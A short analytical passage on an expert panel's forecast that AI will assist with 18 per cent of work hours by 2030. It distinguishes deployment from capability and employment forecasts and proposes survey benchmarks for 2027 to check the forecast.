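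Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that the same institute's panel expects AI to assist with 18 per cent of work hours by 2030, up from about 4 per cent. This forecast covers only deployment. In the panel's separate forecast of capability, the median expert gives an even chance that by 2030 AI will succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The report gives no matching figure for employment or pay, so it would be wrong to quote the 18 per cent as a forecast of job losses. A forecaster who expects losses should add a forecast of employment or pay, for example that a smaller share of Americans aged 25 to 54 will have jobs in 2030 than in 2025.

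Deployment should be measured by repeating one survey with the same question, because a share of hours can differ from a share of tasks. If Todd's 5.7 per cent is close enough to use as a starting point, the share has to grow by about 26 per cent a year to reach 18 per cent by the end of 2030, and would be 9 per cent at the end of 2027. A share well below 9 per cent at that point would suggest that the direction was right but the date too early. A share near 12 per cent, Todd's own forecast for 2027, would suggest that the panel had again expected change to come too slowly. If the share rises on schedule while employment holds steady, the panel will have been right about how people use AI, but its forecast will not have justified predictions of mass unemployment.
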